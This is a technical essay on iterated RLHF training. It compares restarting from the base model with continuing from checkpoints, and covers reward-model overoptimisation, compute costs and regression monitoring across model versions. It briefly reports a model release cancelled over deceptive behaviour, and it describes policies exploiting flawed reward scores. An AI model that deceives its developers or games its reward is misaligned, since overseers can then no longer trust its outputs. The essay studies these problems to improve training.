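If $v_e$ stays fixed, a higher score still means a better answer, though the improvement is smaller than the increase in score. But errors tend to grow as the policy moves away from the data. If $v_e$ rises from half of $v_t$ to three times $v_t$ while the score doubles from 1 to 2, true quality falls from 0.67 to 0.5. New comparisons reduce $v_e$ for the kind of answer the policy now gives.

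In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured when reward model scores stopped being reliable. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. Then they trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. The two scores were close until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. The scores may have become unreliable earlier, because reward models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

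Overoptimisation also showed in the answers. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

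Old comparisons remain useful after a refresh, especially if the policy restarts. A restarted policy begins with the base model's answers and may later produce answers like those of earlier rounds, so the reward model has to score both kinds well. A continued policy starts with answers similar to those in the newest comparisons. The best data for the reward model may therefore depend on where the policy starts.

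### Anthropic's weekly retraining

Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers compare pairs of its answers during conversations. They added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models on the combined data and new policies against those reward models, and repeated the process roughly every week. They called this "iterated online RLHF", and in each iteration they trained a new model instead of training the previous one further. The fixed starting point was a language model of up to 52 billion parameters that they had already trained to behave as if it had a prompt describing a helpful assistant.

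The researchers were concerned that RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, which would also narrow the data for the next round. To counter this, they let crowdworkers talk to several snapshots at once, from different points in training and different rounds.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained on a fixed dataset. But the newer models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment. One run used about 44,000 comparisons from the original dataset. The other used the same number, split evenly among the original data, answers that an early reward model had selected from several samples, and answers from the iterated policies. Everything else was the same, and crowdworkers again preferred the model trained on the mixture. This is good evidence for refreshing the data while keeping some of the old data,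 but the experiment didn't test the effect of the starting weights.

The comparisons also became harder to predict as the answers improved. The final reward model correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices in 74% of held-out comparisons from the original data, 70% of those involving selected samples and 67% of those from the iterated policies. This is probably because good answers differ less from one another, in which case each later improvement to the reward model would require more labels.

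### Llama 2's lost rhymes

Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of the Llama 2 chat model while people supplied new comparisons every week. For the first four, it used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples several answers to each prompt and trains the model on the one a reward model scores highest.

Through the third version, Meta took these answers only from the preceding version. The models improved overall, but version three was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data, and reported that this considerably improved performance and dealt with the regression. Meta had noticed the problem by reading outputs and published no figures for the change, so the sizes of the regression and the later improvement are unknown.

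A remark about sampling temperature indicates that Meta started each new version from the base model. If it did so for version three, rhyming got worse despite the restart, evidently because the samples from version two contained too few good rhymes to teach the skill again. Keeping older samples in the training data apparently did protect the skill.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues compared the starting points directly. Their policy was Pythia-410M after supervised fine-tuning. Most of their reward models had 70 million parameters, and some had 160 million. They used a reward model with seven billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the true quality of an answer.

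In each of four rounds, the researchers sampled two answers from the current policy for each of 1,000 instructions and used the gold model to choose between them. They then trained a new small reward model, and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds, but used four for the one that restarted on only the newest data.

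The researchers mostly varied one factor at a time, either the reward model's data (the newest comparisons, all comparisons or a sample of constant size) or the policy's starting weights, so the results don't cover all nine combinations equally. They tested all three data options with a restarted policy. The policy that continued from the last checkpoint used sampled comparisons, so it is fairest to compare it with the restarted policy that also used them.

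With restarts, all three data options improved on the first round. In that round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the SFT model. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at that distance. Training the reward model on all comparisons worked best, with the clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats. The sampled option did slightly better than using only the newest comparisons. Part of the advantage of using all comparisons must come from quantity, since the reward model had four times as many in round four as in round one.

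The choice of starting weights made a larger difference:

| Policy starts from | What the weights carry over | Result over four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | Nothing from earlier rounds | Improved each round and was the most robust |
| Blend | Part of the change from each round | Improved on average but did not catch up with restarting |
| Last policy | All changes so far | Overoptimised again in round two and did not recover |

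The mean gold score of the continued policy stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, while the policy restarted with sampled comparisons kept improving. The gap between the two is informative, but zero has no fixed meaning on this scale because the Bradley–Terry model only determines differences between scores.

The blended start uses linear interpolation. At the end of each round, it moves the starting weights a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the weights that the round produced:

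$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}.$$

Write $\Delta_i$ for the change in weights during round $i$. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = \theta_{\text{SFT}} + \eta\,(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_{k-1}).$$

Setting $\eta$ to 0 means restarting, and setting it to 1 means continuing from the last checkpoint. In between, interpolation shrinks each round's change once, but later rounds don't shrink it further. If $\eta$ were 0.5, half of the change from a bad first round would still be in the starting weights of round four, unless rounds two and three happened to reverse it. This fits what Wolf and colleagues saw in individual runs, where interpolation helped on average but could not correct the seeds that had badly overoptimised.

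### What made the continued policy fail

The continued and restarted policies differed in their starting weights, their anchors and their total amount of training. The anchor probably mattered least. It moved with the continued policy, which in theory lets drift compound, but the penalty for diverging from it barely restrained either policy. The penalty coefficient was only 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats lowered the reward by 0.02 points, which on the Bradley–Terry scale is the difference between a 50% and a 50.5% chance of winning a comparison.

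Total training is harder to rule out as a cause. By the end of round four, the continued policy had gone through 24,000 PPO steps and the restarted one through 6,000. The continued policy may have done worse because it trained too long against faulty scores, whereas short restarts in Koh and colleagues' self-training runs did worse partly because they had trained too little. Wolf and colleagues themselves recommend early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart.

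Even so, the damaged weights hindered training in later rounds. In round three, both policies trained for 6,000 steps against a reward model trained on newer comparisons. The policy that started from the SFT model improved, but the one that started from an overoptimised policy did not. Wolf and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to a loss of entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become too alike.

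The experiment is good evidence for restarting after a policy has overoptimised. It is weaker evidence against continuing from a policy whose training stopped before that point, because the continued chain had already overoptimised by round two.

Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from all rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods beat training one reward model on all the comparisons. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest came close to matching it by round four. Interpolated policies also benefited substantially from the larger reward model, and the researchers suspect these policies could match restarts after more rounds. The ranking may therefore change with larger models, and 160 million parameters is still very small.

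Another limit is that the gold model is itself a reward model, so a policy that scored well on it might still disappoint people. Gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four whichever method the researchers used. They argue that restarting limits how far a policy can improve, since each round discards the previous round's optimisation. The concern is reasonable, but none of their continued or interpolated policies did better than the restarted ones, so the experiment didn't measure any such limit.

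### A continued chain that did not regress

Continuing worked better for Dong and colleagues. They did their own supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of Llama 3 8B, then ran three rounds of DPO with 20,000 prompts each. For every prompt, the current policy generated several answers, a fixed reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. Each round started from the last checkpoint, but the reference model was always the SFT model.

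Anthropic restarted from the base model each round, but they continued from the last checkpoint because it was faster. They report that this halved the training time with no drop in performance. The size of the saving suggests that they trained each round on only the newest batch of prompts. Three such rounds would process three batches, while three restarted rounds that each trained on everything so far would process $1 + 2 + 3 = 6$. This would also match their comment that the model saw the same data in a different order, although their written algorithm lists all the earlier pairs as training data in every round.

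On AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of answers that corrects for length, the win rate rose from 10.2% for the SFT model to 31.3% after the three rounds. A single offline run of DPO reached 22.5%. The final policy beat the SFT model on four of six academic tests but did slightly worse on the two programming tests, falling from 65.2 to 64.6 and from 62.3 to 60.8. These results suggest that a continued chain can improve without much forgetting, but they don't show how a restarted chain would have scored.

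There were also signs of drift. Answers became much longer than the SFT model's, possibly because the reward model scored longer answers higher, so the researchers tested a length penalty. Some settings reached 44.8% on AlpacaEval 2 but did significantly worse on the academic tests, and the researchers did not choose them for the main model. Their good result therefore depended partly on accepting a lower win rate to avoid that loss.

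Their penalty was also much stronger than Wolf and colleagues'. With a coefficient of 0.1, a divergence of 10 nats reduces the reward by 1 point, compared with 0.001 points in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. The thousandfold ratio is only a rough guide, because one team trained with DPO and the other with PPO, and their rewards may be on different scales. But the fixed anchor and strong penalty together pulled the continued policy towards the SFT model, a pull that was almost entirely absent in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

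### Updating after every 64 choices

The most ambitious case for continuing comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. At Google DeepMind, they trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on simulated human choices between answers. The simulator was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback. They compared four procedures:

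| Procedure | Where the answers come from | How the models train |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The initial policy | One reward model, then one policy, each from its initial weights |
| Periodic RLHF | A policy updated every 400 batches | Both models restart from their initial weights on all choices so far |
| Online RLHF | The current policy | Both models continue after every batch of 64 choices |
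| Information-directed exploration | The current policy, with answers chosen to be informative | Both models continue, and the reward model also estimates its own uncertainty |

Information-directed exploration uses a reward model with 100 additional sets of small networks, whose estimates of an answer's quality can differ. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 answers, and the algorithm selects the pair on which the networks' predicted preferences differ most to be labeled. If every network already predicts the same winner, another label would improve the reward model little. In one example, the least informative pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

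The complete method matched offline RLHF's performance at 200,000 choices with fewer than 20,000, a saving of more than tenfold. This doesn't mean that continuing saves ten times as many labels as restarting. If $n$ is the number of choices that each procedure needs to reach the same win rate, the saving is a product of three parts:

$$\frac{n_{\text{offline}}}{n_{\text{exploration}}} = \frac{n_{\text{offline}}}{n_{\text{periodic}}} \times \frac{n_{\text{periodic}}}{n_{\text{online}}} \times \frac{n_{\text{online}}}{n_{\text{exploration}}}$$

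The first ratio is the gain from collecting new answers, even with restarts. The second is the only one that compares restarting with continuing. The third is the gain from exploration combined with a larger final part in the reward model. Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates of all four procedures, but the tenfold figure is the product of all three ratios, which could be, for example, 2, 2 and 2.5.

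Even the middle ratio reflects more than the difference in starting weights. Online RLHF updates the policy that generates answers after every 64 choices, while periodic RLHF updates it after every 25,600. Before its first update, periodic RLHF collects the same kind of data as offline RLHF, so its restarts can't help at 20,000 choices, where the complete method achieved its headline saving. Asghari and colleagues acknowledge that a shorter period would improve periodic RLHF, but say that retraining so often requires a lot of computation.

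The online policy also gets more training from each label. For every 64 choices, it trains on pairs of answers to 128 prompts, including the answers with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. The researchers count each pair in both orders, which gives 512 pairs, compared with 128 for each batch in a periodic or offline run. This additional training could explain some of the advantage.

### The collapse that the nudge prevents

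Asghari and colleagues found that the performance of earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then fell sharply. Returning to a checkpoint from before the fall, or lowering the learning rate to delay it, gave worse results than their own solution, an "affirmative nudge".

Their update raises or lowers the probability of an answer according to how likely the reward model thinks it is to win. If answer $Y$ beats $Y'$ with estimated probability $p$, the signal for $Y$ is $p - \tfrac12$. The same pair in reverse order gives $Y'$ a signal of $\tfrac12 - p$, so the two add up to zero. The nudge adds a small positive constant $\epsilon$ to both:

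$$\left(p-\tfrac12+\epsilon\right) + \left(\tfrac12-p+\epsilon\right) = 2\epsilon.$$

The winning answer still gets the stronger signal, but the pair as a whole now gets a slight push towards higher probability. One plausible reason this helps is that making a losing answer less likely can shift probability to answers that the policy hasn't sampled and nobody has judged. The upward push partly offsets that shift by making the sampled answers more likely, much as a little supervised training on them would.

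The collapse shows that a simple continued chain can deteriorate, as Wolf and colleagues also found, so the two sets of results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Wolf and colleagues recommend restarting from the SFT model, while Asghari and colleagues changed the update so that the chain could continue. Asghari and colleagues also anchor the policy to a moving average of its own weights, with recent weights counting more. This discourages sudden jumps but wouldn't stop slow drift away from the initial model.

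In the evaluation, the simulator compares answers to 1,000 held-out prompts from the same collection as the training prompts. A rising win rate is therefore good evidence that a model has learned the simulator's preferences, but not that it has kept abilities these prompts don't test. The researchers developed all four procedures by trial and error and chose to describe only their main features, without enough detail for others to reproduce them.

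They expect the saving to reach a thousandfold at one million choices, where their method would match offline RLHF with one billion. This comes from fitting each procedure's win rate $w$ after $n$ choices to

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}.$$

For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 choices to a thousandfold at a million, the exponent $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for their method as for offline RLHF. If it were only 1.5 times as large, the saving at a million choices would be about 71-fold. The prediction also extends the offline curve from 200,000 choices to one billion, a factor of 5,000. The measured tenfold saving is therefore much stronger evidence than the projected thousandfold one.

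### How far a policy moves between refreshes

Differences in how long each policy trained before it got new feedback may explain much of the disagreement.

| | Wolf and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Asghari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 410 million parameters | 8 billion | 9 billion |
| Policy training between refreshes | 6,000 PPO steps | About two passes of DPO | Two updates |
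| Anchor when continuing | Last or interpolated start | SFT model | Moving average of the policy |
| Result of continuing | No recovery from overoptimisation | No drop observed | Collapse without the nudge, steady gains with it |

By the earlier formula, about 14% of the old answers still resemble the policy's current ones if it has moved 2 nats since the last comparisons, but one in 22,000 does if it has moved 10. Collecting new comparisons often keeps the policy close to answers that someone has recently judged, so each round is less likely to seriously damage the weights. When new labels arrive slowly, a strong penalty for moving away from a fixed anchor can have a similar effect.

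Most developers can't get human judgements after every two updates. A team that collects comparisons weekly and trains for thousands of steps on each batch is closer to Wolf and colleagues' set-up than to Asghari and colleagues', even if its model is larger. For that team, continuing looks safest with an anchor at the SFT model, early stopping and a check against fresh human judgements before the next round. Without these safeguards, Wolf and colleagues' results favour restarting.

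Researchers could test this explanation with fairly little compute by repeating Wolf and colleagues' continued chain with 1,500 steps per round, so that its total training after four rounds matched one restarted run. They could then add a stronger penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and train the reward model on all comparisons in both arms. If the continued chain then did as well as the restarted runs, its earlier failure would be due mainly to long, unrestrained rounds. If it still did worse, the old weights would be a more serious problem.

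### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

The starting weights also matter to outside evaluators. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI scrapped the release in September 2026 because the model didn't meet safety standards. A developer in that position can try to repair the rejected checkpoint or return to earlier weights.

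Some developers state which weights they started from. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* describes returning to the pretraining checkpoint between two stages of reinforcement learning. Version histories can be less clear about this. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a conversational model between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before launch and eight afterwards. The developers tracked user engagement, human win rates and reward model scores, along with changes in formatting, sentiment and mistaken refusals, and report sustained improvement.

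That record is useful for judging the product, but either procedure could have produced it. A continued model can improve by building on its last checkpoint, and a restarted one can improve because its dataset keeps growing. To tell which procedure was used, an outsider would need to know which checkpoint each version started from and which model served as its anchor.

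## What each procedure costs

Restarting usually takes more compute than continuing, mostly because it trains on old data again. Suppose that every round adds $D$ tokens and that training makes one pass over its dataset. A chain that continues on the new data alone processes $nD$ tokens in $n$ rounds. Restarting on the accumulated dataset takes $D$ tokens in the first round, $2D$ in the second and $nD$ in the last, so the total is

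$$D(1+2+\dots+n)=\frac{Dn(n+1)}{2}.$$

After $n$ rounds, the ratio between the two totals is $(n+1)/2$, which is 5.5 for ten rounds and 50.5 for a hundred. Making several passes multiplies both totals by the same factor and does not change the ratio.

Neither formula depends on the starting weights, so continuing on the accumulated dataset takes as much compute as restarting on it, and a STaR-style restart on the newest batch takes no more than continuing on that batch. Koh and colleagues' continued runs used less compute than their restarted ones, but both trained only on the newest solutions, so the continued runs presumably saved compute by reaching their best round sooner.

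### Ten supervised rounds

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual estimate of training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a model with 8 billion parameters and rounds of 50 million tokens, one pass over a round's data takes 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

| | Tokens | FLOP | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
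| Continue on new data, ten rounds | 500 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.003% |
| Restart on everything, ten rounds | 2.75 billion | 1.32 × 10²⁰ | 0.02% |
| Pretrain the same model | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 100% |

To convert FLOP into money, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that a data-centre GPU costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use 15% to 35% of its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At $2 an hour and 25% of peak, the ten restarts take 148 GPU-hours and cost about $300, while continuing takes 27 GPU-hours and costs about $54. For almost any team, this difference is too small to justify choosing one procedure over the other.

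The quadratic growth matters more in long chains. With weekly rounds for two years, $n = 104$, and restarting every week processes 5,460 batches in total. This takes compute equal to 1.8% of pretraining and costs roughly $29,000 at the same rates, compared with about $560 for continuing.

### Restarting when the dataset has doubled

A cheaper schedule restarts only when the dataset has doubled since the last restart, and continues on the new batch in between. Over 16 rounds, training starts from the base in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which together process $1+2+4+8+16 = 31$ batches. The other 11 rounds process one batch each, so the total is $42D$, compared with $136D$ for restarting every round and $16D$ for continuing. Whenever $n$ is a power of two, the total in batches is

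$$(2n-1) + (n-\log_2 n-1) = 3n-\log_2 n-2.$$

The schedule therefore never costs as much as three times continuing, however long it runs.

| Rounds | Continue | Restart at each doubling | Restart every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10D | 21D | 55D |
| 16 | 16D | 42D | 136D |
| 52 | 52D | 109D | 1,378D |
| 104 | 104D | 224D | 5,460D |

However, the stretches between restarts get longer. After the restart in round 64, the next comes in round 128, so drift can build up for 63 rounds. A fixed interval avoids this. With weekly rounds and a restart every 13 weeks, the total training over two years is $564D$, about a tenth of what restarting every week requires. Over a much longer period, the total again grows quadratically, though more slowly, unless each restart trains on a sample of constant size.

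### Why reinforcement learning is expensive to repeat

A supervised restart reads finished examples from disk. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the stored data consist of prompts and ways to score answers, and the policy has to generate the answers as it trains. A restarted policy can't reuse its predecessor's training samples without going off-policy.

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute for GRPO into sampling, policy updates and reward evaluation. For a model that uses all $P$ of its parameters on every token, generating a token takes about $2P$ FLOP, training on it takes $6P$, and scoring it under an anchor takes another $2P$. Excluding reward evaluation, the total is about $10P$ per sampled token, the same compute as about 1.7 tokens of ordinary training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*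 (2025) uses a similar conversion to give reinforcement learning and ordinary training the same compute budget.

By that count, sampling is only a fifth of the arithmetic, but it tends to take most of the time because a GPU that generates answers one token at a time leaves most of its capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning as a whole uses 5% to 20% of peak speed, and their appendix gives a lower range of 1% to 10%. If everything except generation runs at 25% of peak, sampling takes 56% of the time when generation runs at 5% of peak and 76% when it runs at 2%. Checking answers can add a lot more time. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* says that the checking program's running time may dominate when execution is slow or there are many tests.

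Reinforcement learning yields little information per token sampled when tasks are long. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers a task that takes over a million tokens and ends in a pass or a fail. The result carries at most one bit, so the model learns less than one bit per million tokens generated. Supervised training on a saved solution has a target at every token, which is one reason it can recover an ability faster than searching for it again with RL.

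*Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training search agents, reports that supervised fine-tuning of a nine-billion-parameter model took about 240 GPU-hours and reinforcement learning took about 1,536, although it ran for only 100 steps. Each step used 16 prompts with eight attempts each, so an attempt took about seven GPU-minutes on average.

Ten continued rounds of that reinforcement learning would take 15,360 GPU-hours. If every restart had to repeat all the earlier training before making further progress, ten restarts would take 84,480 GPU-hours, an extra $138,000 at $2 an hour. But if a restarted policy reached the same level in 100 steps each time, restarting would cost nothing extra. Wolf and colleagues gave restarted and continued policies equal training per round, and the restarted policies still did better. In their set-up, only the reward model needed more training compute, when it used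 all comparisons. The compute needed to regain earlier progress probably lies between the two extremes, and a team can measure it by restarting once and counting the steps.

Frequent restarts become impractical because each one trains again on all the earlier batches. The 200,000 training prompts that Asghari and colleagues used make 3,125 batches of 64. Restarting every 400 batches, as in their periodic procedure, means processing about 4.6 times as many batches as a single pass. Restarting after every batch, which would match how often their online method updates, means processing 1,563 times as many. The roughly tenfold saving in labels that they report for their full method thus depends on updating more often than is practical with restarts.

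### How much compute now goes to post-training

A full restart from a pretrained base repeats all of post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that come after pretraining. Post-training took little compute compared with pretraining until new reasoning techniques appeared around September 2024. Before then, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

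Four accounts by developers give a sense of the range: *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and *Introducing Composer 1.5* (Cursor, 2026). Cursor makes a programming tool, and Composer is its own coding model.

| Model | Post-training relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% | Compute cost |
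| Olmo 3 Think 32B | About 19% | Days elapsed, 9 against 47 |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Compute |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from another DeepSeek model, R1, and the 0.2% presumably excludes R1's own training. Olmo's nine days include several attempts at each stage with different learning rates and other settings, so repeating only the best attempt would be quicker. Even so, the change is large. Ten full restarts at DeepSeek-V3.2's ratio take at least as much compute as pretraining the model once, and at Composer 1.5's ratio a single restart does.

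In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the most efficient share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute increased, but the model had only 20 million parameters. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) predicts that the best share first rises with the total budget and then falls, and that pretraining always takes the largest share.

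### Saving the gains as data

A developer can avoid repeating much of the reinforcement learning by using outputs from models already trained that way as supervised training data. For *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding from the same base model. The specialists then generated training data for the final model. Models trained on those data scored only slightly below the specialists, and further reinforcement learning effectively eliminated the difference.

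DeepSeek used this method to combine several specialists, but the same steps would preserve one round's gains through a restart. If, using *Glasseek*'s figures, supervised training on saved solutions takes 240 GPU-hours and 20 steps of reinforcement learning, taking another 307 GPU-hours, close the gap with the earlier policy, the restart would take 547 GPU-hours instead of 1,776 for both original stages. The 20 steps are a guess, and the saved solutions can pass on the earlier policy's unwanted behaviors along with its abilities.

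### Storage, evaluation and delay

Storage is a minor cost and can favour restarting. At two bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of the eight-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB, so all 104 weekly checkpoints take about 1.7 TB. The text used to train them, at roughly four bytes per token, takes about 21 GB. Curating that text is more work than storing it, and the developer may also have to delete users' data on request.

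Both procedures need a full evaluation before each release, though a team may be tempted to test only the intended changes after a small continued update. The need is more obvious after a restart, because every answer comes from a newly trained model. If people review some of the answers by hand, the evaluation can cost more than the GPU time in the supervised example.

Delay can matter more than either. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor updates its model from users' reactions. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from the current checkpoint, adjusts the weights, checks the result for regressions and deploys it, all in about five hours. A 30-day month has room for 144 cycles. Restarting from the base model in every cycle, with all the data collected so far, would take 72.5 times as much training over the month as continuing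 from the last checkpoint, and the last restart alone would have to train on 144 cycles' data.

A long reinforcement learning run is slower still. In *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026), one step on DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 50 minutes on 512 chips. At that speed, a thousand steps take about 35 days. DeepSeek trained the model for thousands of steps, though its own set-up may well be faster. A team that needs to fix a fault urgently can release a version trained further from the last checkpoint, or withdraw the faulty version, while it retrains from the base model.

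### Changes that users notice

A restart can also change answers that nobody wanted changed. Suppose the old and restarted models each answer 90% of questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Then 9% of questions go from right to wrong and 9% go from wrong to right. Average accuracy stays the same, but the product is worse for a customer who relied on the answers that became wrong. A continued model usually starts with most of the previous model's answers, including its mistakes, so a small update should change fewer of them.

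Benchmarks can miss such changes, so developers also compare versions on live traffic. In a test of improvements to Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues found that the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Developers could test a restarted model the same way, preferably breaking down the results by type of user, since gains for one group can hide losses for another. Customers who have tuned their prompts to the old version will need time to retest them, even if the new model does better on average.

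### Moving to a new base model

Developers eventually want to replace the base model. They can train the replacement on the accumulated dataset, but they generally can't transfer a chain of weight updates to it.

A fine-tuning update depends on the specific weights it was trained to change. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the outputs the same, but an update meant for the first unit now changes the second. Two separately pretrained models differ by far more than one swap, and if their layers have different sizes, one model's update can't be added to the other at all. An update may partly carry over if the new base is the old one with further pretraining.

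DeepSeek repeated post-training even when the new base model was closely related to the old one. To make an experimental version of V3.2, it took the base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus, added a more efficient attention mechanism and pretrained it on another 944 billion tokens. It then applied the same post-training strategy as before. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports closely matched ratings for the two models on ChatbotArena, where users compare answers. That is encouraging for anyone who has to reuse a post-training recipe on a new base, but these two bases were unusually similar.

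Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor made the model from Kimi K2.5, an open model by Moonshot, through further pretraining and then reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that Composer 2.5 is built on the same Kimi checkpoint, and announces that Cursor and SpaceXAI are training a much larger model from scratch with their "combined data and training techniques". They can reuse the data for the larger model, but almost certainly not Composer's weight updates.

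Developers change base models at different intervals. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the GPT-4o base, and that OpenAI's gains came from post-training alone for 18 months. OpenAI has not confirmed this. In the supervised example, 18 months of weekly rounds would accumulate 3.9 billion tokens, and training a new eight-billion-parameter base on them once would take about 210 GPU-hours.

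The new base may need a new search for good settings, which can cost far more than that final run. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training of released models made up 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's over slightly later periods. Much of the rest went to experiments and synthetic data. A restart from the same base can reuse settings that already work.

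A team that kept only its last checkpoint can still move to a new base model by having the old model write answers and training the new base on them. This takes extra sampling, and it passes on the old model's current behaviour without the human examples that might correct it.

Old samples may also be worse than what the new base would write. Supervised training imitates its examples, so a stronger model trained on a weaker one's answers can lose quality. In reinforcement learning, DeepSeek excluded some low-scoring old answers that the current policy had become much less likely to write, because learning from them could destabilise training. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on another model's samples is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

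The prompts, tests and human-written answers should be safer to reuse with the new base than the model-written answers. Before reusing the model-written answers, the team can give the new base a short round of instruction training, have it answer a few hundred of the old prompts, and ask reviewers to compare the old and new answers without knowing which is which. If the new answers usually win, the team can keep the prompts and regenerate the answers. Generating all 3.9 billion tokens would take about 350 GPU-hours at one answer per prompt and 5% of peak speed, which is more than the training takes. Old preference judgements need a similar check, because they compare answers that the new model may never give.

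## Detecting drift, tracing a fault and reproducing a model

After each round, a team should compare the new checkpoint with the previous release to see what the latest round changed, and with the frozen base to see how far all the rounds together have moved the model. If the team compares only with the previous release, it can accept ten small shifts in the same direction without noticing that they add up to a large one.

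### What to measure each round

To track KL divergence from the base, the team can sample answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$ from the base once, at temperature 1, and keep them. In each round, both models score those same answers:

$$D(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{new}) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[\log p_{\text{base}}(y_i \mid x_i) - \log p_{\text{new}}(y_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

A high $D(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{new})$ means that the new model is unlikely to write what the base model would, so this direction is useful for finding lost behaviour. Sampling from the new model and reversing the subtraction gives $D(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{base})$, which is more sensitive to new behaviour. The log should record the direction and whether the figure is per token or per answer, since 0.02 nats per token amounts to 4 nats over a 200-token answer.

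Neither direction of the KL divergence detects a rare habit well. If a phrase goes from one answer in 10,000 to one in 100 and nothing else changes, $D(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{new})$ is 0.009 nats and $D(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{base})$ is 0.036. Ordinary training would add enough divergence to hide both. Listing the words whose frequency has risen most relative to the base model is a crude check, but it would catch something like the goblins.

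To measure output diversity, the team can sample several answers to each of a few hundred prompts and count how many pairs of answers to the same prompt match. If a share $c$ of the pairs match, the effective number of different answers is $1/c$. For example, if eight samples contain three different answers that appear 5, 2 and 1 times, $10 + 1 = 11$ of the 28 pairs match, so the effective number is about 2.5. If this number falls round after round, the model is losing variety even if every answer is correct.

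The team also needs test tasks outside the training data, because scores on the trained tasks can stay level while other abilities decline. Singh and colleagues found that restarting did better only on a set of problems they hadn't trained on. Test questions can leak into the accumulated dataset, for example when users paste them into a chat, so the team should search each new batch for them.

Safety tests should count both the harmful requests that the model fulfils and the harmless ones that it refuses, since a change in training can improve one and worsen the other. Old attacks are worth keeping because they show whether later training has undone a fix. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra describes regression tests against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods, along with new rounds of automated attacks, which show whether the model has learned to resist only the old ones.

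### Why averages hide losses

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied what they call negative flips, questions that an old version answered correctly and its successor got wrong. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. The negative flip rate is the share of questions the old version answered correctly that its successor gets wrong.

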